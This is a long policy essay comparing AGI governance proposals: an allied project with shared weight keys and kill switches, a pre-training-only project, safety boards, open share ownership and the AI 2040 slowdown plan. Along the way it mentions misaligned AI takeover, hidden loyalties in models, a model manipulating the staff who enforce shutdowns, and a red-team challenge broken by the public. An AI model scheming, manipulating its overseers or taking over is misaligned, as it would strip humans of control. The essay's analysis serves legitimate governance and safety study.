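The project would have nine founders: the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, which already share secret intelligence, and the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany, which supply essential parts of the chip industry. Forethought leaves Taiwan out of the founding group to make it easier for China to join later as an ordinary member.

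Members would ban training runs above 10²⁷ calculations unless the project approved them and could check that the new model couldn't automate much AI research. The project would hire one or more existing companies to build AGI, and would pay for training runs perhaps 3 or 10 times larger than they would otherwise be.

The United States would own 52% of the project, and the other eight founders would share 15%. All countries that respected the ban would share another 10%. The remaining 23% would go on sale in stages to other countries and to large companies. Countries would have votes in proportion to their ownership, and companies would have none.

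Most decisions would need a simple majority. Major ones, such as setting the AI's goals or releasing a model, would need two-thirds of the votes and two-thirds of the founders (six of nine). Each founder would hold part of what is needed to decrypt the models' weights and have access to kill switches in the data centres, half of which would be in the United States. A permanent agreement would have to replace these terms within five years of AGI or by 2045, whichever came first.

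### Who could stop what

| Decision | What it takes | Who could stop it |
|---|---|---|
| Buying more chips | A simple majority | Only the United States |
| Changing the AI's goals | Two-thirds of the votes and six founders | The United States, any four founders, or members with over a third of the votes |
| An American takeover of the data centres | Force | Any founder with a working kill switch; four founders could also refuse to decrypt the weights |

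Forethought would give the United States control of routine matters because this allows quick decisions and the United States would probably refuse to join without that control. Choosing the company to build AGI would count as a major decision, but hundreds of smaller choices, such as who supplies the software, would not. Over several years, these smaller choices could make the project dependent on American contractors.

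To change the AI's goals, the United States would need five of the other eight founders. If each had a 30% chance of giving in to American pressure, independently of the others, the United States would get its five only 6% of the time. If each had a 60% chance, it would get them 59% of the time. Most of these countries rely on American military protection, so a 60% chance of each giving in is easy to imagine in a crisis.

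The draft treaty is weaker than Forethought's summary of the plan because it requires two-thirds of the votes for a major decision, but not the agreement of two-thirds of founders. The United States would then need only 14.7 more percentage points of the vote, which it could get from outside countries without persuading any other founder. If only voting shares counted towards the total, the United States would have two-thirds by itself at the start, before anyone had bought the 23 points on sale. It would also have two-thirds if companies, whose shares carry no votes, bought 22 of those points.

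### Splitting the key

If the American government seized the data centres, it would bypass any vote, so the other founders would have to rely on the encryption and the kill switches. Forethought's *An international project to develop AGI* suggests using Shamir's Secret Sharing for the encryption.

The key that decrypts the weights would be a secret number. In a simple version, any two of three people can recover that number, such as 7. Somebody chooses a random straight line that crosses the vertical axis at 7, such as y = 7 + 3x, and gives each person one point on it: (1, 10), (2, 13) or (3, 16). Two points are enough to draw the line and find the 7, but a line through only one point could cross the axis anywhere. Requiring six of nine people would take a curve with powers up to x⁵, which needs six points to draw.

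This protects a model in storage much better than a model in use. Chips can't run a model without decrypting it, so once the founders had combined their shares, working copies would exist in American data centres. Hardware might still keep the weights sealed. But *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) finds that proposals for international control of AI generally depend on mechanisms, including enforcement built into chips, that governments can't yet rely on.

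### Who would dare to use a kill switch

Forethought concedes that the United States might not accept kill switches that foreign leaders could use on its soil. In a milder version, each founder would own some of the chips and could destroy only its own. If the United States owned half, it would keep that half even if everyone else destroyed theirs. Under Gan's assumption that quadrupling computing power doubles the speed of research, American researchers could then continue at about 71% of the previous speed.

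A government could also use its kill switch by mistake or for some unrelated purpose. If each of nine governments had a 2% chance per year of doing so, the chance of a shutdown would be 17% in any one year and 60% over five years. By then, hospitals and businesses might depend on the project's AI. Requiring two governments to act together would prevent many accidents, but it would also give a government that was seizing the project more time to stop the others from shutting it down.

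*AI 2040* describes a similar arrangement, in which the United States and China could disable each other's chips. Critics of that arrangement point out that nuclear deterrence relies on clear warnings. Radar can detect incoming missiles, but experts might disagree for weeks about whether an AI project had become dangerous. "Intelsat for AGI" has the same difficulty. The other founders would notice soldiers entering a data centre, but they might never notice that an American team had secretly retrained a model.

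### Shares for outsiders and a temporary agreement

The 10% of profits set aside for countries that respect the ban is meant to give them less reason to steal the models, attack the data centres or start a rival project. Half would be split equally between countries and half by population. If the project made $1 trillion a year in profit, and 150 countries with 7 billion people qualified, a country of 10 million people would get about $405 million, or $40 a person, while India would get about $7 a person. These countries would also get access to some of the models and a promise that members wouldn't use AI to violate their sovereignty. However, the members would decide who qualified, so an outside country could do little if the members changed their minds.

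Forethought's *AGI and World Government* (2026) argues that the agreement should be temporary because nobody knows how to design good institutions for a world with superintelligence, and people would probably design better ones after more thought and with AI's help. It also recommends fixing each country's votes in advance, since otherwise a country might gain control by creating millions of digital citizens.

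The draft treaty sets a deadline for the permanent agreement but no penalty for missing it. In the original Intelsat, the interim terms continued after the target date. The founders of an AI project could instead agree to cut the American share of the votes by, say, ten percentage points for every year of delay, which would give the United States, as the strongest member, a reason to negotiate. But the United States would still have to accept losing votes at a time when it might no longer need its partners.

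### A project that only does pre-training

Another design would keep a single project but limit its role. Forethought suggests restricting the project to safety testing and pre-training, the long first stage of training in which a model learns general patterns from huge amounts of data. The project would have to share models close to its best with several private companies, which would adapt them and compete to sell them. In one version, there would be more than five such companies, and the law would ban the project from every other business.

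The project couldn't charge the public monopoly prices or use its profits for lobbying, and customers could choose among suppliers. That should lower the pluralism loss, l. Western companies also wouldn't race each other to pre-train larger models. But companies can improve a model a great deal after pre-training, so some of the race might move to post-training unless the law limited that too.

The design does less to reduce q, the probability of entrenchment. In the version with more than five companies, the project could also turn its models into AI researchers for its own use, because it would need them to improve and test later models. Its staff might then have exclusive access to the most capable AI in the world, even if they couldn't sell it. A hidden loyalty in the original model could also spread to every company's products.

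How the companies get the models affects both security and the project's power over them. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) describes an allied project that could transfer its weights securely to licensed companies or public agencies in each member country, which would adapt them and sell access. Each copy is another target for thieves. If a foreign intelligence service had an independent 20% chance of stealing from each holder, it would have a 74% chance of getting at least one copy from a project and five companies. The project could instead keep the weights and let companies adapt the models on its own computers, but then it could cut off any company that displeased it.

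### Safety divisions inside a national project

In *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project*, Hastings-Woodhouse (2025) assumes that the US government has centralized AGI development and asks how to run the project safely. Under the proposal, Congress would create a board of civilian technical experts with legal power over the riskiest steps, such as starting a large training run, using a new model internally or giving it access to more systems. Before each step, the technical staff would have to show that it was safe, and a supermajority of the board would have to approve it.

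Several groups would work separately from the people building the AI:

- A risk monitoring team would estimate the chance of catastrophe at each step, without deciding whether the project should accept it.
- An audit team would check whether staff followed the safety rules and whether the rules worked.
- An intelligence division would track China's progress. Several Manhattan Project scientists later thought that inaccurate reports about German and Soviet work had made their own project less cautious.
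- A verification team, probably at a national laboratory, would develop ways to check compliance with a future treaty, so that the government could still choose to slow down.

Any member of the technical staff could stop a training run immediately. Someone would have to justify this in writing within an hour, and longer pauses would need approval from increasingly senior people, up to the board. Whoever carried out the order would have no contact with the model, in case it had learned to manipulate people.

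These measures would mainly lower the catastrophe probability, c. Hastings-Woodhouse does ask for a plan to counter an internal coup, possibly through an emergency shutdown or military intervention, but says concentration of power in general is beyond the paper's scope. The board would judge technical safety and leave strategic uses to others. If a president wanted to use a safe, obedient model against political opponents, the board might have no grounds to refuse.

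The board's independence is also doubtful. The president would probably nominate its members and the Senate would confirm them, much as they do for the Nuclear Regulatory Commission. In June 2025 President Trump dismissed Christopher Hanson from that commission, and Hanson said he had been given no cause. Members of an AI board who expected the same treatment might hesitate to stop a training run that the president wanted to continue.

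### Conditions for ending restrictions

A monopoly or a cap on computing power might do less damage if everyone knew when it would end. Finke considers several possible conditions for relaxing a cap and grades each condition on accuracy (how well it tracks the real danger) and verifiability (how easily governments could agree that it has been met).

| Condition | Accuracy | Verifiability | Precedent |
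|---|---|---|---|
| A fixed date | Low | High | High |
| No serious AI incidents | Medium | High | Low |
| Creation of a global AI project | Medium | High | Low |
| Enough progress in safety and preparedness | High | Medium | Low |

A fixed end date for the cap is easy to check, but the danger might be just as great when that date arrives. Someone who wanted to keep the cap could cause an AI incident on purpose. If the cap ended only once a particular country joined a global project, that country could keep the cap in place by refusing to join.

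Progress in safety is the most accurate condition, but it is hard to write a test for. Finke describes a case in which testers spent about 3,000 hours trying to make an AI system produce harmful answers, and none succeeded on all ten test cases. When the developer opened the challenge to the public, several people did so within five days.

Under Finke's proposed five-year agreement, a new organization would work out the conditions. If governments can't agree on them by the end of the five years, they can extend the agreement for two years or let it end. This prevents a temporary cap from becoming permanent by default, but the cap could end while AI is still dangerous.

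A deadline would work less well for a single project than for a cap on training runs. Developers can start larger runs without anyone's help once a cap expires, but ending a single project's monopoly requires its owner to give up models, chips or legal privileges, and the owner may be strong enough to refuse.

### Promises to people who can no longer enforce them

In its research note on a single Western project, Forethought doubts that such safeguards would be as reliable as competition. A company that stops selling good AI loses customers to its rivals, but a monopoly's duty to share its models is "a matter of policy, not competitive survival", and politicians can reverse a policy. Forethought also asks what would stop an extremely powerful project from ignoring the checks on it, and says it has seen no plan that seems nearly robust enough.

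Competition can disappear too. If the leader pulled away as fast as Cotra fears, a market with three companies could turn into a monopoly without anyone breaking a promise. Forethought's argument is strongest while several companies have similar abilities.

*AGI and World Government* makes a more troubling argument for an allied project. The project's board would probably have the final say over what its AI aims to do. If AGI then led quickly to superintelligence, the project might be able to automate nearly the whole economy, build an army and disarm other countries without bloodshed. It could then choose whether to share that power. Forethought thinks a private company is the least likely to reach that position, since its government could step in. A group of allied governments would be harder for outsiders to restrain, because it would have more military power than one government and could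 include every essential chip supplier. So although adding members makes it harder for one of them to take over, it also makes the group more dangerous to everyone else.

Speed would also weaken the internal checks. Qureshi quotes Rose Hadshar of Forethought, who doubts that checks and balances evolved over centuries for humans will work on vast numbers of fast AI workers. If AI made research 30 times faster, a board that met once a month would have to review two and a half years of progress at every meeting. For this reason, Hastings-Woodhouse wants a hard limit on how much AI can speed up the project's research.

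The AI itself might provide the most durable protection. Forethought's draft treaty would require goals that prevent the AI from being loyal to any one country or person. An AI that refused to help with a coup would partly replace the safeguard that soldiers and officials used to provide by refusing. But this would last only if nobody retrained the AI, so the founders would need to guard the training process at least as carefully as the data centres.

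### Every plan has a near copy

In a debate about *AI 2040*, one critic argued that for any plan that spreads power, there is a nearly identical plan in which the people carrying it out keep the power. If they are strong enough to carry out the first plan, the critic said, they will prefer the second. A nearly identical version of "Intelsat for AGI" would have the same treaty, votes and buildings, but its kill switches wouldn't work.

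One of the plan's authors replied that concentration of power comes in degrees, and that joint control by several governments, some of them real democracies, would be much less bad than one dictator. The objection also treats the people in charge as one group with one aim. Nine governments that wanted to keep all the power would still have to agree on how to divide it, and the smaller ones would have good reason to fear that the United States would cheat them next.

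That reply doesn't help much if one government can make the kill switches alone. The founders could reduce the danger by having their own engineers inspect the switches and regularly test them on a few machines, so that a broken one would be discovered. But a country with 52% of the votes could cancel the tests, unless the treaty classed cancelling them as a major decision.

### Putting durability into the formula

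An estimate of q for a project with safeguards should include the chance that they fail. Suppose q is 25% if they hold and 45% if they fail, and there is a 40% chance of failure. The overall figure is

q = 0.6 × 25% + 0.4 × 45% = 33%

These numbers are invented, but they show how much an analyst would miss by assuming that every safeguard works. The table uses the earlier worked example, in which q is 23% without the project, d is 0.2, l is zero and c starts at 50%.

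| Chance that safeguards fail | Overall q | Cut in c needed to break even |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 25% | 1.0 point |
| 20% | 29% | 3.1 points |
| 40% | 33% | 5.4 points |
| 100% | 45% | 13.8 points |

With perfect safeguards, almost any improvement in safety would justify the project. The required improvement is more than five times as large if the safeguards have a 40% chance of failing.

Adding more safeguards helps only if they fail for different reasons. If any one of three safeguards would be enough, and each has an independent 40% chance of failing, all three fail only 6% of the time, and q is about 26%. But if there is a 30% chance that the host government ignores the treaty, and this would defeat all three at once, the chance that they all fail rises to about 30% and q to 31%, even if each still has a 40% chance of failing overall. A fourth voting rule would do little to reduce that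 shared risk. Chips located abroad or a capable rival company might do more, because neither depends on the host government's consent.

The chance of failure also depends on how long the project lasts. A 40% chance over five years is the same as a steady risk of about 10% a year. If the project lasted only two years, the chance would fall to about 18%, and q to just under 29%. The risk is unlikely to stay steady, though, since a project's leaders would find it easier to ignore the rules as their AI improved. A short term also lowers q only if the monopoly ends on time, and the people who would have to end it have the most to lose.

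## What published comparisons of one project and several conclude

People who compare a single project with the alternatives disagree, partly because of doubts about safeguards. Davidson and Hadshar lean against a single Western project, while their Forethought colleague William MacAskill leans towards an international one. Bostrom (2025), in *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI*, prefers companies whose shares anyone in the world can buy. The AI Futures Project wants dozens of companies in many countries to advance slowly together. The comparisons cover different sets of options, so two can reach opposite verdicts without contradicting each other.

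### One Western project or several

In a December 2024 research note, Davidson and Hadshar compare centralizing Western AGI development with leaving it to several regulated companies. They use "centralizing" to mean merging all the Western AGI projects or shutting down all but the leader, so that only one organization does pre-training. "Western" in practice means American, because they assume AGI will arrive too soon for anyone outside the United States and China to build it.

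The note considers racing, security and power. A single project would reduce racing between American companies, but its effect on the race with China is unclear. Pooling chips could lengthen the American lead, but China might centralize too, or try to slow the United States down, for example by blockading Taiwan.

A merger could also either improve or weaken security. It leaves fewer systems to attack, but a big enough project could be harder to protect than the companies it replaced. In Hadshar's example, the government replaces three companies of 100 employees each with a project of 1,000. The merger would also give China more reason to steal the models. Davidson and Hadshar therefore expect a merger to help more against weaker thieves than against China.

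The comparisons conclude more confidently that a single project would concentrate power. It would have no Western rival able to expose its misconduct, and less reason to sell its best AI to anyone else. It would also work more closely with the government, partly because several companies would have to share the president's attention.

Their best guess is that centralization is "probably net bad" because of this concentration of power. They hold more firmly that the answer is very unclear, and they list ways they could be wrong:

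- The government might be able to secure one project but not several.
- Regulation might fail to restrain racing between companies.
- China might not speed up much, in which case centralizing would lengthen the American lead.
- Somebody might design a single project that reliably shares its AI and resists coups.
- AI takeover, or the spread of world-ending technologies, might be likely enough to outweigh the danger of concentrated power.
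- A very good single project might be achievable, or only bad versions of several projects might be.
- Centralization might be inevitable after all.

The second item looks weakest. Davidson and Hadshar think it is "pretty feasible" to prevent the worst effects of racing through regulation, though they concede that it is hard to regulate such a young field well. Two years later, Congress had passed none of the licensing bills before it, and companies had made only voluntary commitments.

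### Why a low c matters so much

Davidson and Hadshar put the chance of catastrophe from misaligned AI (c) below 10%. In the worked example, a single project raises q from 23% to 35% and d is 0.2. If c starts below 11.8%, as it does on their estimate, the project would do more harm than good even if it made AI perfectly safe.

Their estimate leaves out misuse and war, which c includes. But if those added five points, bringing c to 15%, the project would still have to remove three quarters of the risk. The result doesn't depend on a big rise in q either. If c started at 10% and q rose only from 23% to 28%, the project would have to remove nearly half the risk to break even.

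A reader with a much higher c could easily reach the opposite conclusion. Suppose a single project cuts the risk of catastrophe by a fifth, however large that risk is, and again raises q to 35%.

| Starting c | Expected value with several companies | Expected value with a single project |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.73 | 0.66 |
| 40% | 0.49 | 0.49 |
| 75% | 0.20 | 0.29 |

The project breaks even at a c of 40%. For someone who puts c at 75%, it would be worthwhile even if it removed only a twentieth of the risk.

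Pessimism alone doesn't justify a single project, though. Davidson and Hadshar also doubt that centralizing would significantly reduce the risk of AI takeover, because China would speed up. If the project removed none of the risk, it would still make the surviving futures worse, so even a c of 75% would be no reason to build it. A pessimist who wants a single project therefore has to disagree with them about China or regulation as well. They say they haven't modelled the trade-off, so this is a reconstruction of what their estimate implies.

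### The good version and the bad version

The invented figures below illustrate Davidson and Hadshar's claim that the quality of an arrangement matters much more than the number of projects. They assume a d of 0.2 and no loss of pluralism.

| Arrangement | c | q | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Several companies, well regulated | 20% | 20% | 0.67 |
| Several companies, badly regulated | 40% | 30% | 0.46 |
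| Single project, accountable | 15% | 25% | 0.68 |
| Single project, unchecked | 35% | 50% | 0.39 |

If the good and bad versions of each arrangement are equally likely, several companies are ahead of a single project by only 0.03. Getting the good version instead of the bad one adds 0.22 for several companies and 0.29 for a single project. On these figures, a government with an even chance of regulating companies well should merge them only if it has at least a 60% chance of running a single project well.

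This is a good reason to work on safeguards that help in either case, such as ways to detect hidden loyalties. It is a weaker reason to stop caring about the number of projects, because the number affects which version people get. Congress can fix bad regulation of three companies after a scandal, but it might not be able to undo an unchecked monopoly.

### One bad apple or one good apple

A critic commenting on the note argued that every extra AGI project is like another draw from an urn containing safe and unsafe AIs. One unsafe AI could be catastrophic because killing or extorting people is easier than protecting them, and even a safe AI that arrived three months earlier might not help much. The critic therefore wanted few draws and a careful inspection after each.

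Davidson replied that one responsible company might make the others safer. It could find a way to align AI and share the method. It could also produce strong evidence that ordinary training leads to scheming AI, which would make every developer more careful, or show its rivals that safe development can be profitable.

Suppose each developer has an independent 40% chance of aligning its AI. With five developers, there is a 92% chance that at least one succeeds but only a 1% chance that all of them do. With a single project, both chances are 40%. The best number of developers therefore depends on whether the world needs only one aligned AI or needs every AI to be aligned.

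Davidson expects the good apple to matter more for the next few years, but thinks this could reverse once superhuman AI can design weapons that could end the world. In a later exchange, he said he had become more worried about races and guessed that two projects are probably better than either one or six. That seems a sensible compromise, because a second project gives the first a competent critic and a sixth would mostly add to the racing.

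Davidson and the critic also used "centralization" differently. The critic counted any regulator that decides who may train which models as centralization, but Davidson didn't, and expects the best arrangements with several companies to include such a regulator. Much of their dispute is about who should own the models, since both would accept central approval of dangerous training runs.

### An international project

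In January 2026, Forethought published MacAskill's comparison of an AGI project run by the United States and other governments, most of them democracies, with three alternatives.

| Alternative | Why an international project might be better | Why it might be worse |
|---|---|---|
| A US government project | Other countries can restrain the United States; more legitimate; perhaps a longer lead | More bureaucracy; harder to keep secrets |
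| Private companies under regulation | Less racing; more time to make AI safe; perhaps better security | Power is easier to abuse; less innovation |
| A UN project | More feasible; fewer concessions to autocracies; less risk of deadlock in the Security Council | Less legitimate; China is less likely to join, which could lead to racing or conflict |

MacAskill tentatively thinks an international project is the most desirable feasible option. He expects most of the benefit to come from two features. A monopoly would let the developer slow down at the most dangerous moments, even if only for a few months at a time, and shared control would make it harder for the leading country to become a dictatorship. He hesitates mainly because nobody has governed anything this way before, a committee of governments might decide badly, and well-regulated companies might concentrate power less.

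He would even accept reaching AGI sooner. The project would pay for much larger training runs than companies could afford, to get far enough ahead that it could pause and resume development when it chose. This is a gamble on the project's restraint, because if it never used its lead to slow down, it would only have made the danger arrive sooner.

The case for shared control relies on the premise that leaders of democracies rarely want to be dictators. If each of nine leaders had an independent 10% chance of wanting to be one, the chance that at least five did would be less than one in a thousand. But the United States would hold 52% of the votes under MacAskill's plan, so for ordinary decisions only one leader's ambitions would matter. The protection therefore depends on the other founders' power to block major decisions and shut down data centres.

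The earlier illustrative table put q at 18% for an allied project and 23% for several companies. With those figures and a c of 50%, the allied project would be worthwhile even if it raised c by two points. If the allies couldn't stop the United States in practice, q would be 25%, as for the national project, and the allied project would have to cut c by one point to be worthwhile. MacAskill's verdict therefore depends less on c than Davidson and Hadshar's does, and more on whether America's allies could stop the United States.

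It's also unclear whether the United States would join. MacAskill suggests that other countries could offer it money, researchers and first claim on advanced chips. They could also threaten to withhold chipmaking equipment, close their markets to American AI, or build their own "Airbus for AGI". These threats are most believable if governments expect AI to start improving itself very quickly, but MacAskill thinks American leaders will more likely see AI as on the scale of electricity or the internet.

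### When the first AGI project becomes a government

Forethought's companion note *AGI and World Government* gives another reason for an international project. It argues that whoever builds AGI first might end up governing the world without planning to, if superintelligence follows too fast for anyone else to catch up or intervene.

How likely this is depends on how fast AI improves, how long the improvement lasts, and how much of it the project can achieve without outside suppliers. Progress might hit bottlenecks and let competitors catch up within months, and existing governments would then carry on much as before. Forethought doesn't give a probability, but thinks the danger is serious enough to influence who should build AGI.

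If the project might become a world government, Forethought would rather have governments in charge than a company, because company boards were not designed to hold political power and a chief executive could deceive or ignore them. It also prefers several governments to one, and a coalition of democracies to a project run by every country. It cites a survey of 24 countries in which 64% of people thought rule by a strong leader or the military would be a good way to run their country, compared with 31% in the countries most likely to join an AGI project.

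Forethought also argues that including every country would add fairly little diversity of values. Moving from one ruler to 100 million represented citizens multiplies the number of people by 100 million, while moving from there to the whole world multiplies it by only about 80. The argument holds if each tenfold increase adds the same amount of moral diversity. But if the aim is to give people a say in their own future, nearly all of the gain comes from including everyone else, because 100 million people are just over 1% of humanity.

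The note's conclusions apply only if the project becomes a world government, so, as Forethought itself says, they can't settle whether to create an international project. A company is less likely than a group of governments to become one. Suppose a company had a 10% chance of becoming a world government, with a 70% chance of autocracy if it did, while an allied project had a 40% chance of becoming one, with a 20% chance of autocracy. The allied project would make a far better world government, but its overall risk of autocracy would be 8%, compared with 7% for the company.

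### Shares in place of votes

Bostrom would keep AGI in private companies but let people, pension funds and governments everywhere buy shares in them, including in countries that compete with the United States. The US government would regulate the companies and promise not to seize them. The present industry already resembles this model, so he uses it largely as an argument against nationalization.

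He compares the two using the Gini coefficient, a measure of inequality that is 0 if everybody has the same share of something and 1 if one person has all of it. He estimates a coefficient of 0.90 to 0.92 for share ownership worldwide. An American national project would score 0.96 even if all Americans had an equal stake in it, because the other 95.8% of the world's population would have none. By this measure, stock markets distribute influence and profits more evenly than nationalization would.

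This result is surprising, and it is a fair reply to anyone who assumes that a government project is automatically more inclusive. But a Gini coefficient doesn't measure how many people can stop a bad decision, which matters more for q. Shares can also carry very different amounts of control. In Bostrom's illustration, some shares carry 1,000 votes and others carry one. If founders owned all the 1,000-vote shares, and these made up 0.1% of the total, they would have just over half of the votes. Bostrom would like voting rights to be widely spread too, but a company can sell shares without spreading control, as Anthropic did when it went public with a structure that gives public shareholders almost no control.

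Open ownership could still protect against a coup in other ways. Wealthy and influential shareholders would have a personal reason to oppose a government that tried to seize the company. Courts already enforce property rights, while a new international body would have to establish its authority. Foreign governments that stood to share in the profits might race less desperately, though Bostrom doesn't expect this to make America's rivals give up their own projects today.

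Ordinary law would cover nearly everything else. The host government would set safety standards and could block a product or halt development until the company met them. Governments would remain responsible for protecting consumers and elections and for helping people who lose their jobs. Other countries could regulate AI products at home, and if the company were legally committed to a public mission, they could sue it in American courts for neglecting that mission.

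Law is slow, however, and Bostrom concedes that if AI advances very quickly, much will depend on the judgement of whoever is in charge, as in a military campaign. He suggests regular meetings between the company and senior officials, government staff inside the company, or even a formal partnership. Each of these would weaken the separation between company and government, which is one of the model's main protections against a concentration of power. The model's greatest weakness is that it relies on the government respecting property rights when it has the most to gain by violating them.

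Bostrom takes no position on whether there should be one company or several. With one company, the government would hold back competitors and let the chosen company buy them, which would centralize development as much as a national project would. His preference for open investment is therefore compatible with almost any view of c, because it leaves open whether to risk monopoly in order to reduce racing.

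### Slowing AI while spreading power

Keeping companies evenly matched makes it harder for any of them to seize power, but a close race leaves less time for safety, as Cotra pointed out. In *AI 2040: Plan A*, the AI Futures Project tries to avoid this trade-off by holding everyone back at once. It expects the current race to end in either extinction or a tiny group controlling the only army of superintelligences, and wants to prevent both.

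*What Is AI 2040?* (Hamamoto, 2026) summarizes a sequence that begins in 2029, when the United States and China declare their chips, let each other's inspectors in, and pause all training. Training resumes in 2030, but developers must publish almost all their research. Companies that had fallen behind can then copy the leaders, and rivals can check each new model for hidden loyalties. Because the agreement limits how fast anyone may advance, adding competitors doesn't speed up the race. Governments also prefer progress from adding chips to progress from better algorithms, because they can switch off a data centre but can't recall an algorithm.

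To discourage cheating, China builds its new data centres in Canada and America builds its own in Mongolia, where the other country could easily destroy them. AI matches the best human experts in 2035. Developers then stop making it more capable while they work on alignment, and resume their careful progress toward superintelligence in 2040.

The scenario also describes four alternatives. Eli Lifland, one of its authors, estimated how each would turn out if the United States attempted it from early 2029. These are his median estimates, as Hamamoto reports them, with the range of odds five of the authors gave that each plan would happen. C+ is a variant of Plan C.

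| Plan | Chance of avoiding takeover by misaligned AI | Chance of a great future | Odds of it happening |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: verified slowdown with China, with public research | 72% | 42% | 3–15% |
| B: sabotage China and use the longer lead for safety | 50% | 25% | 8–15% |
| C+: slow down through domestic regulation | 45% | 25% | 8–25% |
| C: the leading company uses part of its lead for safety | 40% | 20% | 10–20% |
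| D: race at close to full speed | 25% | 10% | 25–50% |
| S: halt progress for at least a few years | No estimate | No estimate | No separate estimate |

In Plan B, the plan closest to a national project, the government merges the main American laboratories' staff, chips and algorithms into one project under the president. Lifland gives it a better chance than domestic regulation of avoiding an AI takeover, but no better chance of a great future. One explanation could be that concentrated power spoils some of the futures in which the project prevents a takeover. Another could be the risk of war with China, since Plan B also includes sabotage.

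By Lifland's estimates, a great future is 4.2 times as likely under Plan A as under Plan D. Most of this difference comes from safety, because avoiding an AI takeover is about 2.9 times as likely under Plan A. If humanity avoids a takeover, the chance of a great future is 58% under Plan A and 40% under Plan D, a factor of about 1.5. So on these estimates, Plan A would be much better than a race even if spreading power achieved nothing.

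Lifland says he is very unsure of the exact figures but confident that Plan A is substantially better than B, C or D. Other estimates vary a lot. Greenblatt (2025), another of the scenario's authors, put the risk of AI takeover at 7% for a plan with strong international cooperation and ten years for safety work, and at 75% if almost nobody made a dedicated effort. The comparison may also favour the plan its authors know best. Larsen (2026) acknowledges in *Plan A* that nobody has publicly worked through the competing proposals as a scenario in nearly as much depth. Those proposals may have problems that a detailed scenario would expose, so it isn't obvious which way this biases the result.

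The authors think Plan A is unlikely to happen. Moving from Plan D to Plan A would raise the chance of a great future by 32 percentage points, and moving from D to C+ would raise it by 15. Campaigning for the domestic regulation in C+ is therefore better if the same effort would raise its chance of adoption by more than about twice as much as it would raise Plan A's.

### Who settles a dispute

Plan A describes in detail how governments would count chips and destroy each other's data centres. Critics object that it doesn't explain how governments would decide what companies may do with the chips. In one episode, a training method is banned because most countries, weighted by bargaining power, consider it unsafe. In practice, that could mean the American and Chinese leaders threaten each other until one gives in.

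Governments could refuse to sign because the risk that a future AI seizes power is uncertain, while joining would definitely give a country's main rival the means to cripple its economy. If China's economy came to depend less on AI chips than America's did, China might gain by destroying both countries' chips during an unrelated quarrel. A government would want to know what steps would come before a dispute reached that point. International agreements normally provide a procedure, as the World Trade Organization does for trade disputes.

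A co-author of the plan replied that the team had debated how much structure to include. He thought that openness about research and mutual vulnerability would be a significant improvement even if governments had to improvise case by case, and he invited critics to propose something better. A better procedure may be hard to find, because with only two main powers somebody has to break ties, and neither is likely to give third countries that vote. The plan's weakest assumption seems to be that these same governments will repeatedly make wise decisions about when to pause and what to allow.

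The slowdown could also increase the danger later. Chips keep accumulating while the agreement limits what developers may do with them, and in the scenario they reach the equivalent of 60 billion Nvidia H100s by 2034. If the agreement then collapsed, developers could use those chips for AI research, and progress could be much faster than if nobody had slowed down. Spreading power among governments also doesn't necessarily spread it among people. Others fear that a deal guaranteeing China a share of the future would let an autocracy rule that share forever.

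### Sorting the disagreements

Neither Davidson and Hadshar nor the AI Futures Project favours a single American project. Davidson and Hadshar consider catastrophe from misalignment unlikely, which leaves too little risk for such a project to remove. The AI Futures Project considers it likely but prefers a way of reducing the risk that gives one president less power. A high c is therefore a reason to slow down, but it supports a single project only if no agreement or regulation could slow developers down equally well.

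Forethought's two conclusions are also compatible, since someone could rank an international project first, regulated companies second and an American project last. The real disagreement is whether a monopoly would provide more time, as MacAskill expects, or make China hurry, as Davidson and Hadshar expect.

The conclusions are hard to compare because they rest on different assumptions about what would happen without the preferred policy. A reader of the AI Futures Project's launch post argued that American politicians might take over the AI companies, since the companies are unpopular and the legal powers exist. If that is likely, the alternative to an international project is a national one, and MacAskill's case becomes stronger.

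| Term | What the comparisons disagree about | What follows |
|---|---|---|
| c | Davidson and Hadshar put misalignment catastrophe below 10%; Lifland's estimate for a race implies 75%. They also differ on whether a monopoly would buy time or provoke China. | A single project needs both a high c and a real reduction in it |
| q | *Paths to extreme power concentration* puts most of its 23% on routes through national leaders. Forethought's international plan relies on allies to restrain them, Bostrom on shareholders and courts, and Plan A on rival governments and public research. | The best choice is whichever check would survive a determined president |
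| d | Bostrom notes that a slightly generous owner of 1,000 galaxies could give everyone alive ten solar systems by donating 0.1%. Davidson and Hadshar think concentrated power could lose much of the future's value. | A high d makes a single project easier to justify |
| l | Davidson and Hadshar fear that fewer people would explore different kinds of future. Forethought's world government note sees little extra diversity in going from a coalition of democracies to every country. | A high l favours several developers, or a project that shares its models widely |
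| Baseline | Davidson and Hadshar expect regulation to restrain companies, the AI Futures Project thinks a race is the most likely outcome, and Cotra warns that one company could pull far ahead. | The worse the future without a policy looks, the more centralization seems worth accepting |
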